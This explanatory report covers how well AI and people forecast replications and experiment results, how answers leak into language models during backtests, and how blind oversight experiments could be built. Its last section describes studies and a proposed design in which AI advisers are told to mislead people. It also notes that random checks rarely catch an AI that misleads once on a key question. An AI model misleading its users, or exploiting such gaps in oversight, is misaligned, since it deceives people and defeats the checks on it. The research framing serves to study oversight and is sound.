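None of the markets did clearly better than someone who knew only the base rate. The bots priced all 30 claims between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted that all would replicate, and 17 did. The people did well in psychology and economics and badly in sociology. Thirty claims are too few to show whether mixing people with bots helps, and these results don't suggest that it helps much.

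### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public competition funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. Teams could use any automatic method to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. The centre supplied past replication results for training, starting with 300. For each test claim, it provided a short text, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value. Each team could submit up to three sets of forecasts per round, and only its best set counted for the prizes, which ranged from $3,375 to $15,000.

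| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 31 October 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the results | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best set beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |

#### Round 1: worse than a constant

In the first round, every team scored worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%, though all beat random numbers, which score about 0.33 on average. The fifth of claims with the highest forecasts replicated only four percentage points more often than the fifth with the lowest. The Center for Open Science concluded that picking a constant is much cheaper than building an AI system.

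#### Round 2: training on SCORE's own results

The centre then released the first round's outcomes for training, and in the second round every team beat the 0.25 baseline. Of the fifth of claims with the highest forecasts, 78% replicated, compared with 33% of the fifth with the lowest. The centre's preprint on the two rounds, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports a median AUC of 0.53 in the first round and 0.66 in the second. It also reports that "nearly all" models beat the baseline in the second round, whereas all 15 teams did according to the blog post. The difference may be that the preprint's figure covers every set of forecasts and the blog post's covers only each team's best.

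The release of 132 outcomes most likely caused the improvement. They came from the same programme as the new claims, with the same replicators and definition of success, so teams could learn which features mattered in this collection. However, seven of the 15 teams were new, and the returning teams had had more time to improve their methods, so the training data may not explain all of the improvement.

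The Center for Open Science wants models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone relies on them. The median AUC of 0.66 is also lower than the 0.76 that SCORE's human forecasters achieved, though on different claims. According to the preprint, the top models matched or outperformed earlier efforts on these claims, depending on the comparison. But those models were identified as the best only after the results were in, so the same caution applies to them as to the best of 38 formulas.

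#### Round 3: a new source of claims

In the third round, only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25. Claims with higher forecasts still replicated more often, at 61% for the top fifth and 29% for the bottom fifth. But the forecasts were less well calibrated, and claims with very high forecasts replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests several causes, which probably combined.

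- The base rate fell from 55% to 46%. If a team's forecasts were all 9 points too high, this would add only 0.09², or 0.008, to its Brier score. That is small, but enough to push a team from 0.245 to above 0.25.
- The claims came from a different project, on health behaviour. Patterns that teams had learned from SCORE's results may not hold there. The fall in calibration at the high end fits this explanation, because a lower base rate alone would affect forecasts of every size.
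- There were only 41 claims. Imagine a forecaster who gives every claim either 62% or 38% and is right about the odds. Their long-run score is 0.236, but they would do worse than 0.25 about 17% of the time on 41 claims, and about 7% of the time on 130.

The third round is nevertheless the most informative about practical use, because someone checking a new literature will rarely have 132 replications from it to train on.

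#### Best entries only

The centre's charts show each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the results were known. This makes the first round's failure more convincing, since none of the 30 sets submitted beat a constant forecast, but it makes the later successes less convincing. A team with three attempts has three chances to score well by luck, and a cautious team could submit one set with every forecast close to 50% to guard against a bad score. It would be fairer to count the teams whose first-choice set beat 0.25, with that set named before the deadline, as CASP's entrants name their "model 1".

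The 0.25 baseline is also weak. The teams had the p-values, so a simple formula based on them, such as Vu and Faridani's, would be a harder and more useful baseline.

#### Could teams have found the answers?

SCORE's replicators had finished their work by the first two rounds, so the outcomes existed but were withheld. The centre stated in November 2025 that they were not yet public, and the second deadline passed almost three months before the main paper appeared on 1 April 2026. The paper's reference list dates a companion preprint and the data repository to 2025, but researchers can create such records privately and open them later.

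Any leak of outcomes was more likely to come through people than through documents. The replication paper alone has 292 authors, and by 2023 the Pennsylvania State group held at least 119 SCORE outcomes for its bots. The challenge's web page limits each person to one team but has no rule on whether SCORE's researchers could enter, though its separate terms and conditions may.

The scores suggest that no large leak occurred. A team with the answers would have scored close to zero, but in the first round every team scored above 0.25. In the second round, many claims that failed still received forecasts around 50%. The published results can't rule out that a team knew a few outcomes and gained a small advantage.

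By the third round, SCORE's results were public, so the centre needed claims from elsewhere. It asked for forecasts on 46 claims but could score only 41, because the other five replications were not complete. Some of the 41 replications may also have been unfinished when the forecasts closed, which would have prevented forecasters from learning the results more reliably than secrecy could.

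## Keeping answers from language models that forecast, 2023 to 2026

Human forecasters can promise not to use inside information about a replication, and organisers can exclude researchers who have it. Neither precaution works for a large language model, a program trained on a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The developers rarely know everything in the collection, and the model can't reliably report what was in it. The collection may include the published answers for every target, while a person with a friend in the right laboratory might know the answer for one.

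Waiting for new results is slow, so researchers usually run a backtest. They choose a past date, try to restrict the model to what people knew by then, and ask about events that have happened since. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways later information gets in. Tests outside forecasting can have the same weakness. Dream-Folding-Bench, for example, took its protein targets from a finished CASP round.

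### Training data and cut-off dates

Asking a model only about events after its knowledge cut-off, the date on which its developer says the training data end, may not keep the answers from it. Developers publish this date to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The date may cover only the first and largest stage of training. Developers then train the model further on users' preferences between answers, and that material can be more recent.

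Paleka and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had an official cut-off of October 2023. They asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and the model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and city. Officials had announced the meeting only on 8 November. In October, newspapers were discussing a possible November visit, so the model may have guessed. If its training data did cover the meeting, its first answer failed to reveal this, so asking a model about a result is a weak test for leakage.

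Facts from after a model's cut-off can also reach it through the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat service sends with every question. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cut-off was November 2024.

A model's release date is a safer limit than its training cut-off, provided that nobody changes the model or its instructions afterwards. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a few months between the cut-off and the first question. Developers now release models sooner after the cut-off, so in practice the two methods may give similar dates.

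### Search tools

Good forecasting needs recent news, so many systems let the model search the web. In a backtest, the search has to exclude everything published after the chosen date, and ordinary search engines do this badly. Website owners update pages without changing the date, and an old article can have new comments or headlines beside it. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October.

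Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues treat such cases as strong hints of leakage, since nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine to compare.

Some developers filter out articles that mention later events, but the filter misses some. It can also make the model look better at forecasting than it is. An article may have pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher corrected it, and if the filter removes that article, the model never sees the misleading version that a real forecaster would have read. It is safer to search an archive saved at the time, or only sources with reliable dates, and to rank pages by a simple method such as counting matching words, although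 this makes the search worse.

### Questions that give the answer away

A backtest question can reveal its answer because somebody chose it after the event, like the question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Paleka and colleagues found more examples in published test sets. One set, by Danny Halawi and colleagues, contained only questions that had settled between June 2023 and January 2024. It included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have settled that early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in this set had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in another set.

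Questions that a program writes from old news articles are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set asked whether someone would find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Developers try to balance such sets by adding altered questions with the opposite answer, but simple classifiers still got over 80% of this set's yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions.

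Drawing questions from the news also leaves some out. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so the program is unlikely to ask about its revenue later that year, which would have been zero. A forecaster who assumes that companies survive will therefore score better in the backtest than in real use.

The remedy for questions that settled early is to keep only questions that the organisers could have settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer. This would remove the question about Sudan, because nobody can confirm a "no" until 2036.

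Training a model on past questions also leaks answers. A model that has learned who won an election no longer has to forecast who will win the winning party's primary. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model practises only short-range forecasts, because it has always learned what happened just before each question.

### Later questions or open questions

The two main ways to keep results from a model are to ask about events that took place after its training cut-off, or about events that have not yet happened.

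| Route | Questions dated after the cut-off | Questions still open |
|---|---|---|
| Result in the training data | Possible if the cut-off is wrong or the result circulated early | No |
| Search returns later pages | Yes, unless the search is off or uses an old archive | No |
| Choice of question reveals the answer | Yes | Not through hindsight |
| Model copies human forecasts | Yes | Yes |
| Time until scoring | None | Days to years |

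Open questions are clearly better protected, but scoring them early can give misleading results. If the organisers score "Will this happen by 2030?" questions in 2027, most of the questions that already have an answer will be ones where the event happened. They should wait for the deadline or leave out questions where a yes could be known before a no.

Human forecasts are harder to keep from models. From May 2023, people on the prediction site Manifold bet on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explained their reasoning. A model that has read such a page can match the crowd's forecast by copying it. Organisers of the replication markets could at least collect people's survey answers before anyone saw a price.

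The first two rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge used outcomes that existed but were unpublished. Claims that AI beats top human forecasters have often rested on weaker tests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the papers making these claims used backtests.

### ForecastBench: a live blind round

ForecastBench is the closest equivalent to CASP for language models that forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs it and asks only about future events. The organisers prepare the questions ten days before the deadline. They release them to the AI teams at midnight on the last day, and the teams have 24 hours to forecast them all (ForecastBench, 2025).

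Half the questions are "market" questions from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The other half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated figures, such as share prices and conflict statistics. Paleka and colleagues found that the mix leans heavily towards security and defence, and that the dataset questions follow a few basic patterns.

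Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, concludes that there is no risk of contamination from training data. That is true of the outcomes, but the questions from forecasting sites come with the market price from ten days earlier, so each forecaster sees other people's estimate before answering.

ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records on many earlier questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made forecasts for the benchmark on one day in July 2024. The paper that introduced it, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), reported that they beat the best model (p = 0.01). Superforecasters still led in a later update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), in which the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101.

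#### The parity claim of July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for recent news. The p-value for a difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before, and 17 entries were ahead of them in preliminary results for dataset questions.

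A high p-value means that the data show no clear difference between the two, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. The institute acknowledged this and said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warned that its comparison rests on the 2024 forecasts and becomes less reliable as they age. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

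Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim a week later. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. The superforecasters worked largely alone and made one set of forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. Randomised research has found that teams do better. The institute uses the median of their forecasts, which provides some of the benefit of a group but none of the discussion. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers can make multiple attempts against the same fixed human score, the same problem as with the best-of-three entries in the replication challenge.

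The published scores are also easy to misread. ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score for question difficulty, then reports a Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so that always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions in the spring, against 75.8 for the best AI. By August they had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts had been fixed for two years, and their score fell because the scale moved as harder questions entered the pool.

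#### How much of the score is the market price

In the forum post *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recalculated these scores from ForecastBench's public data and code. Someone who submitted the price shown with each market question would have an index of about 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August, 204 did no better.

ForecastBench's own baseline models ran on the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. The models therefore got nearly all their skill on these questions from the price, yet scored worse than they would have by copying it exactly.

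The best entries improve on the market price. On the adjusted scale, always saying 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, copying the price has about 0.085, and Cassi's system has about 0.055. Copying the price therefore achieves about 85% of the system's improvement over a constant 50% forecast, and 87% of the improvement made by the superforecasters, who also saw the prices. The price is like a template in CASP, so a forecaster should get credit only for improving on it.

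Dominus's headline claim, that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they saw, is too harsh. The test compares them with the price on the day of the deadline, which was ten days newer than the one they saw and more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better than the deadline price, although neither result would remain significant after correcting for 527 tests.

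Good Judgment suspects that AI systems mostly follow the market, and cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market, and according to its own explanation, it relied heavily on market trackers for the April 2026 forecast. Interest rates are a hard case for this argument, because traders with a lot of money at stake have already studied them closely.

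A second live contest also suggests that bots nearly match professional forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is statistically indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time. All these questions were still open when the forecasters answered, so leaked results can't explain the bots' improvement.

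### Forecasting the results of experiments

Skill at forecasting elections or share prices may not carry over to scientific experiments, which measure how a treatment changes an outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another.

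#### Simulated survey respondents

In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments measured 469 effects and had 119,330 participants in total. GPT-4 simulated how different Americans would answer after reading each version of the survey, and the difference between the simulated groups' answers served as the forecast.

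The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The *Nature* abstract gives no figure, but the earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, equalling or surpassing human forecasters.

To check for leakage, Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's cut-off. If the model had mainly been remembering results, the correlation should have fallen sharply for these studies, but it stayed high. This is a better check than trusting the cut-off alone because it compares studies the model could have read about with studies it probably could not. Some results could still have reached the training data through a talk or a news story.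 The correlation also held for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so later researchers can repeat the test on a model that no longer changes.

The forecasts were systematically too large. A correlation doesn't reveal this, because a forecaster who predicted double every true effect would have a correlation of 1. Someone using the forecasts to decide whether a treatment is worth its cost would need to shrink them but would not know in advance by how much, as with the replication markets' prices.

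Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments for the same outcome, with 606 effects in all. Correlations were lower than on the survey experiments, but so were those of pooled experts. The drop would be expected if part of the success on the survey experiments came from knowing which kinds of study produce large effects, because in a megastudy the forecaster has to separate treatments that aim at the same result.

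GPT-4 and human experts also forecast about equally well in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's combined forecasts and the observed effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. One experiment is too little to rank GPT-4 above the experts.

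#### Treatment effects in economics

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked newer models directly for the size of each effect. She gave the models, which had no web access, economists' registered plans for experiments and compared their forecasts with papers whose results first came out in 2026.

Two AI models wrote and checked the questions using only the plans, to reduce the chance that the wording would reveal the results. They produced 14,103 questions from 39 papers. Only 1,459 questions, from 36 papers, had a matching result that Vivalt could convert to a common scale and that passed her checks, so about 90% of the forecasts went unscored. Because authors choose which results to report, the scored questions may be easier or harder to predict than the rest.

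Vivalt also searched for results that had come out early, and dropped any paper with even one outcome already reported in seminar abstracts, slides, a programme report or the press. The models had to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none for the 39 papers she kept but some for papers she had already excluded, which shows that leaked results were a real risk.

The table gives the mean squared error for the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Effects are in standard deviations, and each paper counts equally.

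| Forecast | Reported end of training data or knowledge | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.0348 |
| Zero every time | – | 0.0400 |

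Vivalt left no gap between Astra's cut-off on 30 April and the first papers in May, though Paleka and colleagues recommend a gap of several months. But Opus 4.6 did almost as well as Astra, even though its training data ended at least eight months before these papers came out. Memory of the results is therefore unlikely to explain much of Astra's accuracy.

Five of the 39 studies described pilot findings in their plans. The plan for an audit of nursing homes, for example, reported racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points in its pilot. Such findings make the task easier, though they are not leakage in the usual sense, because an economist reading the plan would have the same information. When Vivalt removed these studies and two other doubtful groups, 16 papers remained. Astra's error rose to 0.025 and the error from using the other papers' average rose to 0.042, so Astra's relative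 advantage hardly changed.

The two simple forecasts at the bottom of the table, zero and the average effect, show how much of Astra's accuracy came from base rates. Forecasting the average effect instead of zero reduced the error by 0.0052. Astra reduced it by a further 0.0135, so about 70% of its improvement over zero came from telling effects apart. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for the average effect. Its small median error is less impressive because many of the true effects were close to zero.

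The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. Ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1 only 65%.

However, the study has no human forecasters. As the closest substitute, Vivalt used an older collection of development studies and predicted each study from others on the same treatment and outcome. After she rescaled those effects to match the new ones, the error was 0.0352, against Astra's 0.0213, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12) and the studies were different. She cites her earlier work with Stefano DellaVigna, *Forecasting Social Science: Evidence from 100 Projects* (2025), as evidence that people's forecasts have predictive power but also systematic errors. We don't know whether economists would have beaten 0.0213 on these 21 papers, and nobody can now run that comparison blind because the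 results are public.

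## Blind tests for AI oversight, 2021 to 2026

Forecasting contests measure how well each person or program predicts, while oversight experiments test whether people can answer questions they couldn't answer alone with help from an AI system they can't independently check. In sandwiching, the usual design, the AI does better than the people supervising it but worse than the experts who grade the results.

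In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used medical advice to illustrate the design. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with outdated studies and amateur opinion. The question is whether people with no medical training can get the model to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

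### The 2022 trial and its answer key

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with a chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions, the practice-exam benchmark MMLU and QuALITY. The QuALITY questions were about stories of about 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit prevented people from reading a story in full. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

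| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. The model's help closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories.

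Bowman and colleagues needed the answer key to decide who counted as a non-expert, as well as to produce the final scores. One person in each group scored far above the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories) and beat the model, so the researchers left both people out.

Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Participants learned little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves. But as the researchers acknowledge, this feedback removed one of the main difficulties of oversight. Supervisors of a more capable AI will have to decide whether their method is reliable without seeing the correct answers.

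The key also showed that the weighted vote was overconfident. It reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but got only 81% of those 84 right.

### Outcome signals

Sandwiching needs an answer key, so it works only on questions that somebody has already answered. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has argued that researchers can learn from science how to go beyond such questions. Scalable oversight aims to get true answers from models even when no human knows or can check them, and scientists regularly discover things that nobody knew before.

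Hubinger names four ways they do this. One is what he calls outcome signals, meaning that some ideas correctly predict experiments or solve practical problems and others don't. Scientists also review one another's work, spend years on problems they care about and share the results, and bet on their beliefs in markets. He is sceptical of peer review because the replication crisis shows that whole fields can learn to produce results that please reviewers but don't hold up. He puts debate between AI systems in the same category, since a debater also has to please a judge.

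He is more hopeful about markets because they reward ideas sooner. An investor can back an idea before anyone has proved it and profit when the proof arrives. In the AI version, developers would train one model to forecast results and reward other models for ideas that change its forecasts.

Hubinger concedes that outcome signals are not enough, since philosophers make progress without experiments and a company that discovers something useful may keep it secret. But his argument points to a better source of ground truth for oversight experiments. A replication result can show whether a forecaster's answer was right even if no expert could have judged it with confidence at the time, so the experimenter doesn't need a human who knows more than the AI.

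### Few oversight experiments have used blind results

Most oversight experiments test debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The experimenters usually have the correct answers from the start.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about short science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judges' ignorance was real, but the researchers had created it by hiding the stories. The researchers warn that debate may work differently on questions that are harder or that draw on extensive scientific knowledge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used fixed labels instead of the experts used in sandwiching. *AI Debate Aids Assessment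 of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy on disputed factual claims, which human judges assessed correctly 70.1% of the time. In weak-to-strong training, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's error-prone labels, then compare its answers with correct labels they already have.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite sides. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

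The debate result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so dropping a mistaken belief and guessing instead would gain them nearly nine points, about half of their improvement. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups of that size, the debate group's final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and its lead over the consultancy group's 48.8% could easily be due to chance.

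The AI judges probably knew many of these facts from training, so the test is a poor guide to questions that neither judge nor debater could have looked up. When Carro and colleagues gave them no particular starting belief, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right 85% of the time before the debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90% and lowered Claude's to 79%, although Claude's drop could be due to chance.

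#### Three tests on future results

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues came close to a blind test of oversight in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), although they were studying whether AI helps forecasters. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities that nobody could know until the end of December, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that month. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a weaker model that was told not to forecast.

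Both groups with GPT-4 Turbo beat the control group. The careful adviser cut the average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased adviser's result is surprising because, when the researchers asked it directly for a forecast, it overshot the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the careful one.

People may have found something useful in the biased adviser's reasoning, and they may have needed only a rough idea of the size of the number. Some participants gave such extreme answers that, before trimming, the group averages on certain questions differed by up to a thousandfold. Schoenegger and colleagues had registered a plan to trim only the control group but then trimmed all three groups.

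The result also depended on one question, the forecast of the computing power behind Bitcoin. Without it, the careful adviser reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. Six questions are too few to rank two advisers, however many people take part. The biased adviser was also merely careless and did not try to lead anyone to a particular wrong answer.

Two other projects scored forecasts in a similar way but are less relevant to oversight. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a competition, run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, in which people made forecasts with statistical models and the organisers scored the forecasts after the events. Schoenegger and colleagues report that one of the competition's systems beat people working alone. The statistical models predated chat assistants, so nobody had to decide whether to believe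 a fluent argument.

In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed small experiments to follow up a research paper and forecast whether a registered event would occur in each. Other models forecast the same events after seeing only the paper and the registrations. The agents had a Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.179 for the average forecast of six outside judges and 0.240 for the base rate. The agents' extra reading gave them no measurable advantage over an outside judge. This suggests a judge may not need everything the designer knows, but the judges were AI models and no human had to supervise them.

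### Predicting an expert's verdict

In 2019 a group of forecasting enthusiasts tried an easier source of ground truth, the opinion of a trusted researcher. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, known for checking claims in non-fiction books, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrial development in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe did. Forecasters predicted how credible she would find each claim after about 45 minutes of research. They did not know which claims she would research, so they had a reason to work on all of them. She then drew eight at random and spent six hours researching them.

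Nineteen forecasters from the organisers' network scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect, roughly the score for giving a 70% probability to something that then happens. Online crowdworkers scored about −4, roughly the score for giving 5%. Van Nostrand's first guesses, for which she had allowed three minutes each, also scored about −4. The network's forecasts cost about 20% more than asking her directly and gave about 73% as much information for each unit of cost, without counting the organisers' time.

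The method did not save money in this trial because the researcher checked most of the claims. It would save money with more claims, since she would spend the same six hours whether there were ten forecasts or a thousand. The organisers would have to raise the payment for each checked claim in proportion to the number of claims, because a forecaster with a 1 in 100 chance of being scored needs a hundred times the prize for the same incentive. SCORE applied the same principle to replications.

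The trial had several weaknesses, and its organisers described it as an exploration. Van Nostrand saw the forecasters' evidence, with their probabilities removed, before she gave her verdicts, so the forecasters could influence the opinion they were predicting. When she later saw their probabilities, she didn't change her verdicts. The crowdworkers were a late addition and had less time and less information about her. More fundamentally, a forecaster who learns to predict one researcher perfectly also reproduces her mistakes. An AI trained this way could at best match the expert, which doesn't help on questions no expert can answer.

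### What oversight experiments can borrow

| Practice | Precedent | Use in an oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Locked submissions | CASP's numbered receipts | Record the AI's advice and each person's answer, and fix the version of the model, before anyone opens the results |
| An independent holder of results | The laboratories and replication teams | Someone outside both the research team and the AI company keeps the results until the deadline |
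| Independent assessors | CASP's assessors, who see only group numbers | People who don't know which answers had AI help settle disputed cases |
| Judging separate from answering | CASP's accuracy estimation, the crystal ranking phase | Give judges finished answers from several systems and measure how much they lose by their choices |
| Base-rate baselines | The replication challenge | Publish the scores for always giving the base rate and for copying the AI |
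| Random checking | SCORE, the decision market | Collect verdicts on many claims and check a few at random |

Locking submissions and using better baselines takes almost no effort. Finding someone independent to hold the results is harder, because in most oversight studies the researchers who design the test also write or download the answer key. Bowman and colleagues tried out their set-up on questions with public answers, and Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves.

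Random checking is more likely to catch frequent errors than rare ones. If experts check a random 5% of an AI system's answers, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of checking at least one of 20 misleading answers, but only a 5% chance of checking a single misleading answer. Random checks can therefore estimate a system's general reliability, but they offer little protection against an AI that misleads people once, on the question that matters most.

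### A worked design

Suppose a replication project has finished 150 studies and agreed to keep the results sealed. The organisers choose one definition of success in advance, because the replication rate in SCORE could range from 29% to 75% depending only on the definition. They also use a model whose training ended before the project produced its first result. The experiment then has five steps.

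1. Each non-expert reads a short description of a claim and privately gives the probability that it replicated.
2. The organisers assign each person at random to work alone, with an honest AI adviser or with one told to mislead. People with an adviser know that it may be either kind.
3. Each person gives a second probability after the conversation, or after more time to think if they have no adviser.
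4. Experts and the AI alone forecast the same claims.
5. The organisers lock every forecast and transcript, the replicators release the results, and an independent assessor calculates the Brier scores.

Asking for a private forecast first shows how far the adviser moved each person. It may also improve the final answers. Bowman and colleagues cite research in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem.

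#### Telling an adviser to mislead when nobody knows the answer

Experimenters with an answer key can tell an AI to argue for the wrong answer. In a blind test they don't know which answer is wrong. They could tell the adviser to argue against its own forecast, but if that forecast is right 70% of the time, the adviser will argue for the right answer in the other 30% of cases. They could instead assign each adviser a side at random and find out later which ones were misleading. Debate also suits a blind test, because experimenters can assign one debater to each outcome without knowing which is right.

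In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with prizes for correct answers. Some worked alone. For the others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human partner argued on each question for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. People working alone got 70.2% right. With Claude, people got 82.4% right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

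A person who consults Claude should therefore expect to do worse than they would alone if it misleads them more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is the 12.2-point gain from helpful advice divided by the 27.3-point gap between the helpful and misleading conditions. It applies only to people who have been warned that advice may be unhelpful and who receive both kinds. The results also combine forecasts, which made up one third of the question pool, with trivia and visual or logical illusions.

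#### The share of the gap recovered

Suppose the non-experts alone have a Brier score of 0.24, the strongest forecaster 0.18 and the group with the honest adviser 0.20. The measure is:

Gap recovered = (score alone − score with help) / (score alone − strongest score)

This gives (0.24 − 0.20) / (0.24 − 0.18) = 0.04 / 0.06, so the group recovered two thirds of the gap. These scores are plausible for replications, where the early markets averaged about 0.19. The non-experts in this example barely beat a constant forecast of 50%.

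If the AI is the strongest forecaster, people can close the whole gap by copying it, so the honest condition alone doesn't measure oversight. The misleading condition tests whether people copy blindly. If that group scored 0.26, the AI's advice would improve scores by 0.04 when honest and worsen them by 0.02 when misleading. Consulting the AI would then improve scores on average as long as it misled people less than two thirds of the time.

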